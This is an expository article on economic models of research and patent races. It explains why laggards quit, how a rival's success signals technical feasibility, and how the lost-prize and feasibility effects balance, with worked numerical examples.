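# Rival success as a signal of technical feasibility in research races

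## Research races and why laggards were expected to quit

A research race is a contest in which several firms spend money on the same innovation and the first to finish takes all or most of the reward. Economists also call it a patent race, since a patent is the clearest example of such a reward.

When one competitor solves part of a hard problem, the others learn that the problem can be solved and that someone is ahead of them. Being behind is discouraging, but learning that the problem can be solved may be encouraging, particularly for a firm that had doubted whether anybody could do it. In the 1980s, economists building the main models of research races looked almost entirely at the discouraging effect. They concluded that under fairly ordinary conditions a firm that falls behind should give up, sometimes even if it is only slightly behind.

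### Two firms, two stages

Suppose firms A and B want the same patent, worth $100 million to the winner and nothing to the loser. The work has two stages, a prototype and then a finished product, and a firm must complete the first before starting the second. The prototype stage costs a firm $8 million a year and the product stage $5 million a year. In either stage, a firm's hazard rate is 0.2 a year. This is the chance per unit of time that a firm still working on a problem solves it, so the average wait is five years. Both firms discount future money at 10% a year. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983).

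The way to solve such a race is to start at the end. A firm alone in the product stage expects to win 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million a year and pays $5 million, a net $15 million. That stream stops when the firm succeeds (at rate 0.2) and shrinks with discounting (at rate 0.1), so it is worth 15/0.3 = $50 million today. If both firms are in the product stage, the stream also stops when the rival succeeds, and each firm's position is worth only 15/0.5 = $30 million. Write V for the prize, θ for the hazard rate in the second stage, c₂ for its yearly cost and r for the discount rate. The two values are then

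M = (θV − c₂)/(r + θ) for a firm alone, and W = (θV − c₂)/(r + 2θ) for each of two.

If A finishes its prototype while B is still working, A becomes the leader and B the laggard. B can spend $8 million a year for a 0.2 chance per year of reaching a position worth $30 million. That chance is worth $6 million a year, so B would lose $2 million a year by continuing, a loss worth $4 million over the expected life of the effort. B therefore quits, and A has the product stage to itself.

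It made sense for B to enter the race. Before anyone had a prototype, the same $8 million bought the same 0.2 chance of being alone in front, a position worth $50 million, so the race was worth $4 million to each firm at the start. But if both firms committed to staying in until the end, each would lose about $0.8 million on average.

In general, the laggard stays only if μW > c₁, where μ is the hazard rate in the first stage and c₁ is that stage's cost. Equivalently, the prize must exceed c₂/θ + c₁(r + 2θ)/(μθ), which is $125 million here. This figure is the stay threshold, the smallest prize at which a laggard keeps working after a rival has moved ahead. The lost-prize effect is the fall in B's expected winnings once A is in front.

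### Why a tiny lead can be enough

B quits because A has already finished half the project. Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that even a tiny lead can make a rival quit. They call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

Suppose a race has a single stage and a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience (the total time it has spent on the problem). Early on, a firm's chance of success is too small to cover its costs, and it continues only because its chances will improve. One firm could make money this way, but if two firms both kept going until the discovery, both would lose money. Firm one starts a day before firm two, and neither can speed up.

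Both firms gain experience at the same pace, so firm one stays a day ahead while both keep working. Eventually firm one has enough experience to break even from then on, even against a rival that never stops, so it is certain to stay. Firm two is still a day short of that point and would lose money by continuing, so it leaves.

Just before that moment, firm one can see that its rival is about to quit and that a monopoly is close, so it will not quit then either. Firm two can work this out too. Staying in would mean spending money only to quit later, so it quits at this earlier point instead. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step back to the start of the race, so firm two never begins.

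This is odd because firm two would be nearly as likely as firm one to make the discovery first if both kept working. A good chance of winning isn't enough to keep it in the race. Discovery is random, so the firm behind could get lucky on any given day, but it can never become the favourite.

### How a laggard gets back in

A firm that is behind will therefore compete if it has some way of becoming the favourite, which the 1983 paper calls leapfrogging. In the two-stage race, a less experienced firm may happen to finish its prototype first, and its prospects then immediately overtake those of its more experienced rival. Knowing this, the firm behind may work on the prototype for a while, even in a race that cannot support two firms to the end. A firm whose rival finishes the prototype first will also stay in the race if its own first-stage experience has raised its hazard rate enough by then.

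Delayed news of a rival's progress can also give a laggard a chance to catch up. In a further model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms move in steps towards a fixed finish line. In each period a firm can take no steps, one, or two, and taking two costs more than twice as much as taking one. Firms see their rivals' moves only after the period ends, so a firm one step behind can take two steps while the leader takes one, and draw level before the leader can react. In equilibrium, at least when the finish is near enough, the leader sometimes takes two steps and sometimes doesn't, while the follower sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits. A firm two or more steps behind always quits, even if the patent is more valuable. Halving the delay halves the gap a follower can survive, and with no delay a follower quits however small the gap.

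### Slowing down, and some doubts

Later models softened the result. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), progress is random and firms choose how hard to work as the race unfolds. The follower need not leave, but the leader makes the greater effort, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro found a similar pattern in a two-stage model the same year. In *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987), when the firms are identical, the leader never drops out and the follower does so only once the lead is significant.

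Economists who study contests with many rounds now call this idea the discouragement effect. The player behind sees little chance of winning and eases off, which lets the player in front win with less effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a tug-of-war that ends only when one side is a set number of wins ahead. However large that margin is, total effort stays below a fixed share of the prize, because the trailing side gives up long before the end.

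Real firms may not behave this way. Doraszelski (2003) objected in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that in these models a race is effectively over once one firm falls behind, whereas in practice laggards often fight back. When Transmeta released a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised a Pentium to match it within about a year. Celera Genomics entered the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog in 1998 and, by Doraszelski's account, finished a draft in 2000, ahead of the public project. Several empirical studies that Doraszelski cites also found laggards trying to catch up in at least some cases.

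A laboratory experiment with the same title as the Harris and Vickers paper, *Racing with uncertainty*, also failed to support the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not move towards monopoly as the gap widened.

A laggard can persist without having learned anything from the leader, as in Doraszelski's model. There, a firm's hazard rate depends on its current spending and the knowledge it has already built up. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Both firms know from the beginning that the discovery can be made.

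### The missing good news

When A's prototype works, B's chance of building its own stays at 0.2 a year, because in the model this hazard rate is fixed and both firms know it. A known hazard rate above zero means that the problem is feasible, that is, solvable at all by the route the firms are trying. In the terms of later models, B's belief, the probability it gives to the problem being feasible, is already 1 and cannot rise. A's success can therefore only make B worse off.

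The tiny-lead argument makes the same assumption, which is still common, since its hazard rate rises along a curve that both firms know in advance. In *Racing to Ruin*, written four decades after the earlier paper and with AI companies in mind, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far two firms will push a technology that might cause a disaster. Each firm's technology advances at a steady, certain pace until the firm decides to stop, and a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits. The firms must decide whether to take the next step, and they always know that they can. This simplification is sensible for a paper about disaster risk, but it rules out the possibility that one firm's advance shows the other what is achievable.

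A small change to the model removes the assumption that firms know the hazard rate. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) lets the first-stage hazard rate be either positive or zero, and firms do not know which. A firm that has tried for years without success has reason to suspect that the rate is zero. The hazard rate is also unknown in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997). Firms in that model become more pessimistic as time passes without an innovation, so they cut their spending and may leave the race even when no rival is ahead. By the same reasoning, a rival's success should raise a firm's estimate of the hazard rate.

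This thought is older than any of the models. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, was writing about secrecy and the atomic bomb. Wiener compared science to codebreaking, in which the most valuable thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. Likewise, according to Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the largest single item of information about atomic explosives that anyone could make public was that they exist. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it quite differently, and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The possibility of building the bomb was the one secret that might have been kept, Wiener argued, and the United States had given it away to everyone. With scientific talent and laboratories so widely spread, others would need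 only a few years. (The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, the year before the book came out.)

Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, not a calculated estimate. The example of the bomb also favours his argument, because a country that builds the second one still has a bomb. The runner-up in a patent race may get nothing, so losing the prize may discourage it even as the rival's success encourages it. Wiener had no reason to weigh these two effects.

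*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which firms do not know how hard the problem is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage first, a firm falls behind, which is always bad for it. But the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm thought. The economist Jay Choi noted that existing models had left out this second effect entirely. The resulting rise in the laggard's belief that the project is feasible can be called the feasibility signal. It pushes the laggard to continue, while the lost-prize effect pushes it to quit.

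## How a rival's success or silence changes beliefs about feasibility

How much a rival's success encourages a laggard depends on how much the laggard doubted feasibility beforehand. Suppose firms A and B are again trying to build a prototype, but now the hazard rate is H a year (the μ of the earlier formulas) if the prototype is feasible and zero if it isn't, and neither firm knows which. Both start out believing with probability a that it is feasible, and each sees immediately when the other succeeds.

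### Years of failure, then a success

If the prototype is feasible, the chance that one firm works for t years without success is exp(−Ht), and the chance that both do is exp(−2Ht). If it is infeasible, both are certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, weighs each explanation of the silence by how likely it was to produce that silence. After t years with no success from either firm, the belief is

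a·exp(−2Ht) / (a·exp(−2Ht) + 1 − a).

Song and Zhao use this formula for the early part of their race, when firms announce a success immediately. With H = 0.2 and a starting belief of 50%, the belief falls to 40% after one year, 31% after two and 12% after five. A firm working alone would still be at 27% after five years, and the further fall to 12% comes from seeing that the rival has not succeeded either.

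One success by either firm raises the belief in feasibility to 1, because nobody can build an infeasible prototype. A firm whose belief had fallen to 12% had expected a hazard rate of 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 a year and now expects 0.2, more than eight times as much. A firm that was 95% sure raises its expected rate only from 0.19 to 0.2, so it has little reason to change its plans. In general, a success multiplies the expected hazard rate by 1/a, where a is the belief before the success.

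The more pessimistic a firm is, the less often it expects either firm to succeed. A firm that thinks the technology is feasible with probability p expects a success at a rate of 2Hp a year. Each success would raise its belief by 1 − p, so the expected gain is 2Hp(1 − p) a year. While neither firm succeeds, its belief falls at that same rate. The two changes cancel because a firm that expected to be more optimistic next year should already be more optimistic today.

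### When the only doubt is how hard the problem is

Researchers sometimes agree that a problem has a solution but disagree about whether finding it will take five years or twenty. Keller and Rady (2010) analyze this case in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*. (Economists use "bandit", after the slot machine, for a gamble whose quality can be learned only by playing.) Successes arrive at a high rate if the gamble is good, meaning the problem is easy, and at a lower rate, still above zero, if it is bad. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the problem is easy by the ratio of the two rates, but never makes it certain.

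If the hazard rate is 0.2 a year for an easy problem and 0.05 for a hard one, a ratio of 4, a rival's success raises a firm's confidence that the problem is easy from 50% to 80%, or from 10% to 31%. The expected hazard rate rises proportionally less. For a firm that starts at 50%, it goes from 0.125 to 0.17, an increase of 36%. The largest possible increase at these rates is 56%, for a firm that starts at 20%. For a firm that starts at 1%, the increase is 8%, because a firm that sure the problem is hard will attribute the rival's success to luck.

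A rival's success therefore encourages a firm much more if it doubted whether the problem could be solved at all. The good news Choi described is consistent with either kind of doubt, but only doubt about feasibility produces the eightfold changes above.

### Why more rivals make silence worse news

With n firms instead of two, the exponent in the formula becomes −nHt. If the belief starts at 50%, two years of silence lower it to 40% with one firm in the race, 31% with two, 12% with five and under 2% with ten. Ten firms working for two years have put in twenty firm-years of attempts, so if the prototype were feasible, one of them would almost certainly have built it.

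Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, show that while nobody succeeds, belief in feasibility falls at a rate proportional to the players' total effort. Their examples are health authorities testing the same new drug and oil companies exploring the same unproven site. Each dry well discourages all the companies, and the first big find brings them all to the site.

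This calculation assumes that firms see each other's results. If a rival may be hiding a success, its silence is weaker evidence of failure. It is still some evidence, because in Song and Zhao's model a firm that has secretly solved the first stage goes on to the second, and finishing that would publicly end the race. Suppose both firms hide every prototype from the start and the second stage also has a hazard rate of 0.2. After five years without an announcement, a firm that has not solved the first stage itself would put the probability that the stage is feasible at 21%, compared with 12% if rivals announced everything and 27% if it had no rival to watch.

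In some races firms can see only whether a rival is still working. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, point out that an uneventful year is then mildly encouraging rather than discouraging, because a rival that carries on may have had a success. A rival's departure is bad news.

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models a race in which each firm starts with private evidence about the project. A firm stays partly because its rival is staying, which suggests that the rival has favorable evidence. When the rival quits, the survivor learns how poor the rival's evidence was, and may quit at once and regret not having left sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. Several firms staying in a race therefore don't necessarily provide independent evidence that the project is feasible.

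### How hard firms work as belief falls

In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms spend less as they become less confident that the project is feasible. Adding competitors has two opposing effects. Each firm tends to spend more at any given level of confidence, but confidence falls faster. At a given date, a race with more than two firms may therefore be more or less intense than a two-firm race.

Malueg and Tsutsui had mostly relied on numerical simulation, but Hussain derived exact formulas for a similar race in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*. In Hussain's model, n firms compete for a prize W. A firm that puts in effort u pays u²/2, and its hazard rate is λu if the innovation is feasible and zero otherwise. In equilibrium, a firm's effort equals its belief that the innovation is feasible times the effort it would choose if it were sure, so a firm that believes there is a 30% chance puts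 in 30% of that effort.

At the start of the race, each firm's effort under certainty is 2λW(n − 1)/(2n − 1), so going from two firms to five raises each firm's opening effort by a third. Later, the faster loss of confidence with more rivals outweighs this increase. Each firm's effort eventually settles at r/(nλ), where r is the discount rate, so each of five firms ends up working two-fifths as hard as each of two would have. Hussain concludes that rivalry dampens innovation in the long run. This is true of each firm's effort, but total effort settles at r/λ regardless of the number of firms.

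It is also odd that effort settles at a steady level while firms grow ever surer that the innovation is infeasible. This happens because Hussain discounts the firms' costs but not the prize. Waiting makes spending cheaper without reducing the prize, so a firm sure of feasibility would spend more every year. In the long run, this growth exactly offsets the effect of the falling belief in feasibility. With no discounting, effort would fall towards zero.

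Firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model pay a fixed cost for every moment they stay in the race. If nobody has succeeded, a firm leaves once its belief that the project is feasible falls below a threshold, called its quitting belief.

Hussain's model also shows how belief affects entry. With a prize of $100 million and an entry fee of $10 million, there is room for five firms if everyone knows that the innovation is feasible, and for three if they believe there is a 50% chance that it is. Below 30%, there isn't room for two. News that raised the belief from 50% to certainty would make room for two more firms if the prize were still available. In both models, however, the race has a single stage and the first success ends it, so a rival's success can't be that news. The models capture how silence affects a race, but a rival's success can encourage other firms only if the race has a stage left.

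### When rivals take different routes

In all these cases the firms share one fate: if the problem is feasible for A, it is feasible for B. But rivals often use different methods. Suppose that with probability s the two firms' routes stand or fall together, and that otherwise they are separate gambles, each with the same chance a of being feasible. If A succeeds, B's route is certain to be feasible in the first case and has its old chance a in the second. B's belief therefore rises to

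s + (1 − s)a.

If B's initial belief a is 20% and s is 0.5, A's success raises B's belief to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. If s is 0.1, it rises only to 28%. A smaller s also weakens the effect of bad news. Proof that A's route is infeasible would lower B's belief to (1 − s)a, which is 10% when s is 0.5 and 18% when s is 0.1.

The value of s is lower when the rival used a different method or had greater resources or skill. If A succeeded with a machine that B could never afford, B has learned little about its own chances. Moscarini and Squintani split a firm's hazard rate into the promise of the project, which all firms share, and the firm's own efficiency, and a rival's success is evidence about both. Choi sums up the encouraging effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" This effect is strongest when the rival is no richer or more skilled than the firm observing it.

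Rivals can also pursue hypotheses that cannot both be true. Klein and Rady (2008), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, imagine two drug companies, one betting that a virus causes a disease and the other that a bacterium does. Exactly one is right, so a rival's success means that a company's own hypothesis is wrong, and a rival's silence makes the company more confident in it. Klein and Rady assume that each company must stick to its hypothesis. If the losing company could switch, it would know which hypothesis to pursue.

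Drug trials offer some evidence on how much shared routes matter. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed clinical development projects from 1997 to 2014 to see how often companies dropped a drug in phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether it works, after a competitor abandoned one of its own. Companies dropped their projects at a 23% higher rate when the competitor's drug used the same technology, and at more than twice the usual rate when it also targeted the same disease. A competitor's failure with a different technology aimed at the same disease had no effect on average.

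This is roughly the pattern we would expect if s were high within a technology and low across technologies. The pattern held when Krieger ran several checks for whether companies had abandoned similar drugs at similar times for reasons unrelated to their rivals' failures. The data cover only failures, though. A rival's failure leaves a bigger prize for the remaining companies, while a rival's success shrinks it, so the response to success may not be equal and opposite to the response to failure.

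Even very different approaches to a problem share its difficulty. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who doesn't know which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is. For example, the researcher might be trying to build an AI model with a new ability without knowing which design will work or how large the model must be. Failure could mean a bad approach or a hard problem, so work on any approach changes the outlook for all the others. Wu finds that the best plan is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. If the difficulty were known, the researcher would never go back.

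Wu's researcher has no rivals. If we add one, the rival's success can make the researcher more hopeful about the problem but less hopeful about its own approach. Suppose B has spent five years on an approach that began with a 50% chance of being sound. A sound approach has a hazard rate of success of 0.5 a year if the problem is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. After five years of failure, B's approach still has a 38% chance of being sound if the problem is hard, but only 8% if it is easy, because a sound approach would probably have solved an easy problem by now. If A then succeeds with a different approach, this suggests that the problem is easy, so B should become less confident in its own approach. It may do best to start again with a new one.

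### Doubtful announcements

So far we have assumed that firms know for certain that the rival succeeded. In practice they often have only an announcement, which may be mistaken or exaggerated. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in odds form. The new odds that the problem is feasible are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the announcement is if the problem is feasible than if it isn't.

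Suppose a firm thinks a problem has a 1% chance of being feasible, or odds of 1 to 99. If the problem is feasible, there is a 20% chance that somebody will announce a solution this year. If it isn't, there is still a 1% chance that somebody will announce one by mistake. An announcement is therefore 20 times as likely if the problem is feasible, so it raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%. The firm should still think the claim is probably wrong. The same announcement would raise the estimate of a firm that started at 50% to about 95%.

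A second announcement from a laboratory that worked independently would multiply the odds by 20 again, raising the first firm's belief from 17% to about 80%. If the second laboratory copied the first one's faulty instrument, its announcement would add very little evidence. Failed attempts to repeat the result, like most of the attempts that followed the 1989 cold fusion announcement, lower the belief. If a careful attempt would reproduce a real result 70% of the time and a false one never, one failure multiplies the odds by 0.3, and the belief drops from 17% to about 6%.

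A rival's claim of success can be doubtful and also come from a different technical route. Suppose a proven success by that route would raise a firm's estimate of feasibility from 20% to 60%. If the firm thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true, and a false claim would leave its estimate at 20%, the estimate rises to only about 40%.

### Three kinds of news in one success

A rival's success can show that the problem is solvable, how to solve it, and that buyers want the result. Only the first of these is the feasibility signal.

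Know-how spillover, or learning how a rival succeeded, raises the laggard's hazard rate or lets it skip a stage. Song and Zhao call this "technology spillover" and distinguish it from an "information update", which is learning that a stage is feasible. In their model, a firm that discloses its solution to the first stage provides both. Its rival becomes certain that the first stage is feasible, but this no longer matters because the rival can start on the second stage immediately.

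News about demand raises V, the value of the prize. It can come from a product that does not surprise engineers, and much of what rivals learned from the popularity of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was about demand. In the models above, every firm knows the size of the prize from the start, so firms cannot learn it from a rival's success.

It can be hard to tell which kind of news a firm is responding to, because even a bare announcement often reveals the method. The best clue is what the firm believed beforehand. A firm that was already sure the problem was solvable learns nothing from the feasibility signal, so if it speeds up after a rival's success, it must be responding to something else, such as the rival's method or a larger market than it expected.

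## When the feasibility signal outweighs the lost prize

A laggard whose rival has just succeeded is surer that the problem can be solved, but has less to gain from solving it. One way to weigh the two effects is to treat the laggard's position as a bet. The bet is worth the firm's belief that the problem is feasible, times what the firm can expect to win if it is, minus the cost of continuing. If the belief is a, the winnings are X and the cost is K, the position is worth aX − K. After the rival's success the belief rises to a′ and the winnings fall to X′. If the cost stays the same, the laggard gains only if

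a′/a > X/X′.

In words, its belief must rise by a larger factor than its winnings (if the problem is feasible) fall.

Suppose the rival's success cuts those winnings by a factor of three, from $60 million to $20 million. If a firm that was 25% sure of feasibility becomes certain, its belief quadruples and its expected winnings rise from $15 million to $20 million. If a firm that was 50% sure becomes certain, its belief only doubles and its expected winnings fall from $30 million to $20 million. A probability can't exceed 1, so a firm's belief *a* can rise by a factor of at most 1/*a*. In this example, a firm that was more than one-third sure can't triple its belief, so its expected winnings fall however convincing the rival's success is.

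The condition is a little too strict, because a rival's success usually lowers the cost of continuing as well. It also determines only whether the laggard gains from that success, not whether it stays in the race.

### Staying, gaining and working harder

When people say that a rival's success "encourages" a laggard, they may mean that the laggard stays in the race, that it is better off than before, or that it works harder. These effects do not always occur together.

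Whether the laggard stays depends on its final belief that the technology is feasible, not on how much that belief rose. In the two-stage race for a $100 million patent, firm B needed a prize of $125 million to stay, even when it was certain of feasibility. If B had started out doubtful and A's prototype had removed the doubt, B would still have quit, because the signal can make a doubtful laggard at most as willing to stay as one that was certain from the start.

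The laggard is better off if its position is worth more after the news than just before it. A firm that has gained will stay in the race, because quitting would leave it with a position worth nothing, but a firm that has lost most of its position's value may stay too.

Whether the laggard works harder depends on the return on a little more effort, which is again its belief that the project is feasible times the value of a success. But no news can make a firm work harder if it was already at maximum effort.

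### Choi's race

Sarıkaya (2011), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Information Asymmetry*, sets out the assumptions of the model that brought feasibility into the theory. Two firms compete for a fixed prize, and the first to complete both stages of research wins all of it. Each firm pays the same cost per unit of time throughout. With some probability the first stage is impossible, and otherwise both firms have the same positive hazard rate of completing it. Both know the hazard rate of the second stage from the start. Completing the first stage earns nothing in itself, and each firm sees immediately when the other has done it.

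After the first success, the laggard is in the same position as B in the 1983 race and has the same reason to quit if the prize is too small. But before that success, a firm in Choi's race was unsure whether the project was feasible, so its position was worth less than B's. It may therefore gain more from the news than it loses by falling behind.

Choi describes such a firm as "ambivalent" about its rival's success. Whether the good news or the lost ground matters more depends on the race, and Choi argues that firms may therefore behave in more varied ways than earlier models allowed.

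Later papers have tended to cite only the encouraging part of this. Song and Zhao say Choi found that one firm's early success always benefits its opponent. Hussain says Choi shows that the follower speeds up instead of dropping out, but also points out that Choi's model does not deal with how intensively firms work. In Sarıkaya's milder version, the follower stays in the race longer instead of giving up at once.

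Choi's own account is the only one that can be true in general. A firm that is already 99% sure the first stage is feasible learns almost nothing from its rival's success, but the rival is now halfway to the prize. The firm is therefore worse off, and it will leave the race if the prize is small enough.

Economists have since given the two effects various names. Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, calls them the strategic effect and the informational effect, and studies the second almost on its own. In Jansen's model, two firms first do research that may show a project is cheap to develop, and only then race to develop it, so a good result informs both firms without putting either ahead. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, a paper by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir on how to run prize contests, calls them the competition effect and the encouragement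 effect.

### A race simple enough to solve

We need a fully solvable model to find out when each effect is stronger. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) has one with nearly the same elements as Choi's.

Two firms race to complete two stages of research, and the first to complete both receives a prize v. If they finish in the same period, each is equally likely to get it. A firm pays c for each period it works. If the technology is good, a working firm completes its current stage with probability p each period, and if the technology is bad, it never succeeds. The technology's quality is the same for both firms and in both stages, so a success in stage one proves that stage two is feasible. The firms see each other's results, do not discount the future, and can stop and restart whenever they like. They can work at part strength, but once either firm has completed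 stage one, each does best by working at full strength or not at all.

Dosis and Muthoo assume that v is at least 2c/p, the amount a lone firm would expect to spend on the whole project, since it needs 1/p periods on average to finish each stage.

As with the earlier race, we start at the end. Suppose both firms have reached stage two, and call the value of each firm's position W. In any period, a firm wins alone with probability p(1 − p). Both succeed with probability p², in which case the firm gets half the prize on average. With probability (1 − p)² neither succeeds and they start the next period where they were. So

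W = p(1 − p)v + p²v/2 − c + (1 − p)²W.

Solving for W gives

W = ½ × (v − 2c/(p(2 − p))).

In the formula, each firm has an even chance of winning the prize and pays c per period until the race ends, which takes 1/(p(2 − p)) periods on average.

Now suppose that one firm, the leader, is in stage two and the other, the laggard, is still in stage one. The laggard needs to complete its stage in a period when the leader fails, because if the leader succeeds the race is over. This happens with probability p(1 − p), and it gives the laggard a position worth W. The laggard therefore stays if p(1 − p)W is at least c. Putting in the formula for W turns this into a condition on the prize:

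v ≥ 2c/(p(2 − p)) + 2c/(p(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the stay threshold. Its first term is the prize at which two firms in stage two would just break even. The second term is the extra prize needed to make catching up worthwhile. If the laggard stays, its position is worth

L = (p(1 − p)W − c)/(p(2 − p)).

The leader collects the prize with probability p in each period, and with probability p(1 − p) it fails while the laggard catches up, leaving it with W. Its position is worth

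F = (pv + p(1 − p)W − c)/(p(2 − p))

if the laggard stays, and v − c/p if the laggard quits.

The stay threshold does not depend on what the firms believed before the success. A laggard that had been 40% sure of feasibility and one that had been 99% sure both become certain, so they make the same decision.

### Two prizes

Suppose p is 0.1 and c is $1 million, so that a stage takes a lone firm ten periods and costs it $10 million on average. The figures in this example are calculated from the model and are not Dosis and Muthoo's own. The stay threshold is then 10.5 + 22.2, or about $32.7 million, and about two-thirds of it is the cost of catching up.

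With a prize of $30 million, W is $9.7 million. The laggard has a 9% chance per period of reaching the position worth W. That chance is worth about $0.88 million, less than the $1 million it costs to try, so the laggard quits. The leader's position is then worth $20 million.

With a prize of $50 million, W is $19.7 million. The laggard's 9% chance is now worth $1.78 million a period, so it stays in the race, and its position is worth $4.1 million. It has a 47% chance of completing stage one before the leader wins, and after that an even chance of the prize, so it wins about 24% of the time. The leader's position is worth $30.4 million, compared with $40 million if the laggard had quit.

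The leader loses $9.6 million because its rival stays, while the rival gains only $4.1 million. The remaining $5.5 million is spent on extra work. Dosis and Muthoo conclude that society would do better if the leader carried on alone, partly because finishing sooner has no value in the model.

The value of the leader's position also drops abruptly, from $22.7 million to $17.2 million, when the prize crosses the stay threshold. The prize would have to rise to about $40 million for the leader to be as well off as it was with a $32.7 million prize and no competitor. A leader may therefore prefer a smaller prize, and it has a reason not to tell its rival about a success that would keep the rival in the race.

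### When the laggard is better off

The laggard's position in the $50 million race is worth $4.1 million after the leader's success. To see whether the success was good news for the laggard, we need to compare this with the position's value just before it.

If both firms are certain that the technology is good, then in any period a firm has a 9% chance of becoming the leader (worth $30.4 million), a 9% chance of becoming the laggard (worth $4.1 million) and a 1% chance of reaching stage two together with its rival (worth $19.7 million). Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes add up to $3.3 million, or $2.3 million after the $1 million the firm spends on the period's work. Dividing that by the 19% chance that at least one firm succeeds gives $12.1 million, the value of the race to each firm before either succeeds. A firm that was certain of feasibility therefore loses about $8 million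 when its rival gets ahead.

A doubtful firm has less to lose, since it may be paying for work on something impossible. It also expects to give up eventually if nobody succeeds. If it believes the project is feasible with probability a, another period's work gives it at most an a × p chance of becoming the leader, so it quits when a falls to c/(pF), about 33% here. The table shows the value of each firm's position at various beliefs before either has succeeded. In every row, a rival's success would change that value to $4.1 million.

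| Belief that the technology is good | Worth before any success ($ million) | A rival's success is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.1 | bad news |
| 90% | 8.9 | bad news |
| 80% | 6.5 | bad news |
| 70% | 4.5 | bad news, just |
| 60% | 2.8 | good news |
| 50% | 1.4 | good news |
| 40% | 0.5 | good news |
| 33% (quitting belief) | almost nothing | good news |

The two effects balance at a belief of about 68%. Below that, the firm is better off when its rival succeeds first, even though its chance of the prize is then only 24%. Above it, the firm is worse off. This illustrates Choi's ambivalence, since a firm may start a race fearing its rival's success and come to hope for it after enough periods of failure.

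Dosis and Muthoo overstate the role of information when they describe a laggard that stays as one for which the positive effect of the information offsets the negative effect of competition. The stay threshold would be the same if everybody had known from the start that the technology was good, in which case the rival's success would provide no information. A firm that was 90% sure the technology was good stays in the $50 million race even though its rival's success has cut the value of its position by more than half.

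The balance at 68% also shows where the simple condition at the start goes wrong. A firm with that belief expects to win $13.1 million on average and to spend $9.0 million. After the rival's success, it expects to win $11.8 million and to spend $7.8 million. Under the simple condition, the drop in expected winnings would make the success a loss, but expected costs fall by about as much. They fall because the race is closer to its end and the firm no longer risks spending up to seven more periods on an impossible problem.

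As the prize grows, these savings matter less. The break-even point falls from about 70% for a prize of $40 million to about 61% for $100 million. For very large prizes it approaches 47%, which is the laggard's 24% chance of winning divided by the even chance it had before. In that limit the costs are negligible and the simple condition is exact. Raising the prize above $40 million therefore makes a laggard more determined to stay in the race, but less likely to welcome its rival's success.

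With a prize of $30 million, a rival's success never leaves a firm better off. The laggard quits whatever it believed before, so its position becomes worthless. Before the rival's success, that position was worth only about $4.7 million even to a firm certain of feasibility, and almost nothing to a firm that put feasibility at 50%, the belief at which firms quit with this prize.

### When the laggard works harder

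In the $50 million race, the firms work at full effort as long as their belief is above about 35%. A firm with a belief of 50% gains about $2.6 million from its rival's success but is already working at full effort, so it can't speed up. A firm with a belief of 90% loses about $4.8 million but doesn't slow down. Neither firm's spending would show a response to its rival's success.

The firms that do respond had nearly given up or had already stopped. A firm that stopped at its quitting belief restarts at full strength as soon as a rival succeeds, provided the prize is above the stay threshold. A return to the race is therefore much better evidence of the feasibility signal than persistence is. (In Choi's model, a firm can't return once it has left.)

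Effort is all or nothing here because each extra unit of work costs the same as the last. If each extra unit costs more than the last, as in Hussain's race, effort will vary more smoothly.

For a rough estimate, we can borrow Hussain's rule that effort is proportional to belief. In the $50 million race, completing stage one is worth $30.4 million to a firm whose rival hasn't done so, about 1.5 times the $19.7 million it is worth to a laggard. If effort is proportional to belief times the value of completing the stage, the laggard works harder only if its belief was below about 65% before the rival succeeded. A full solution of the two-stage race with variable effort would also have to count what the firm would have if it did not complete the stage.

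Sarıkaya solves a two-stage race with variable effort in which everybody knows that success is possible. The laggard reduces its effort, as in the models of the 1980s, because only the lost-prize effect is present. Any feasibility signal has to outweigh this effect before the laggard will speed up.

Laboratory players have been harder to encourage than the model's firms. In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, players who learned that they were behind usually quit.

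### A laggard unsure of its own route

So far the leader's success has made the laggard certain, but a laggard with a different method may still have doubts.

Suppose that after the rival's success the laggard believes with probability b that its own route through stage one is feasible. If it gets through, it will face the same second stage as the leader. Its chance of catching up in any period is now b × p(1 − p), so it stays only if

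b ≥ c/(p(1 − p)W).

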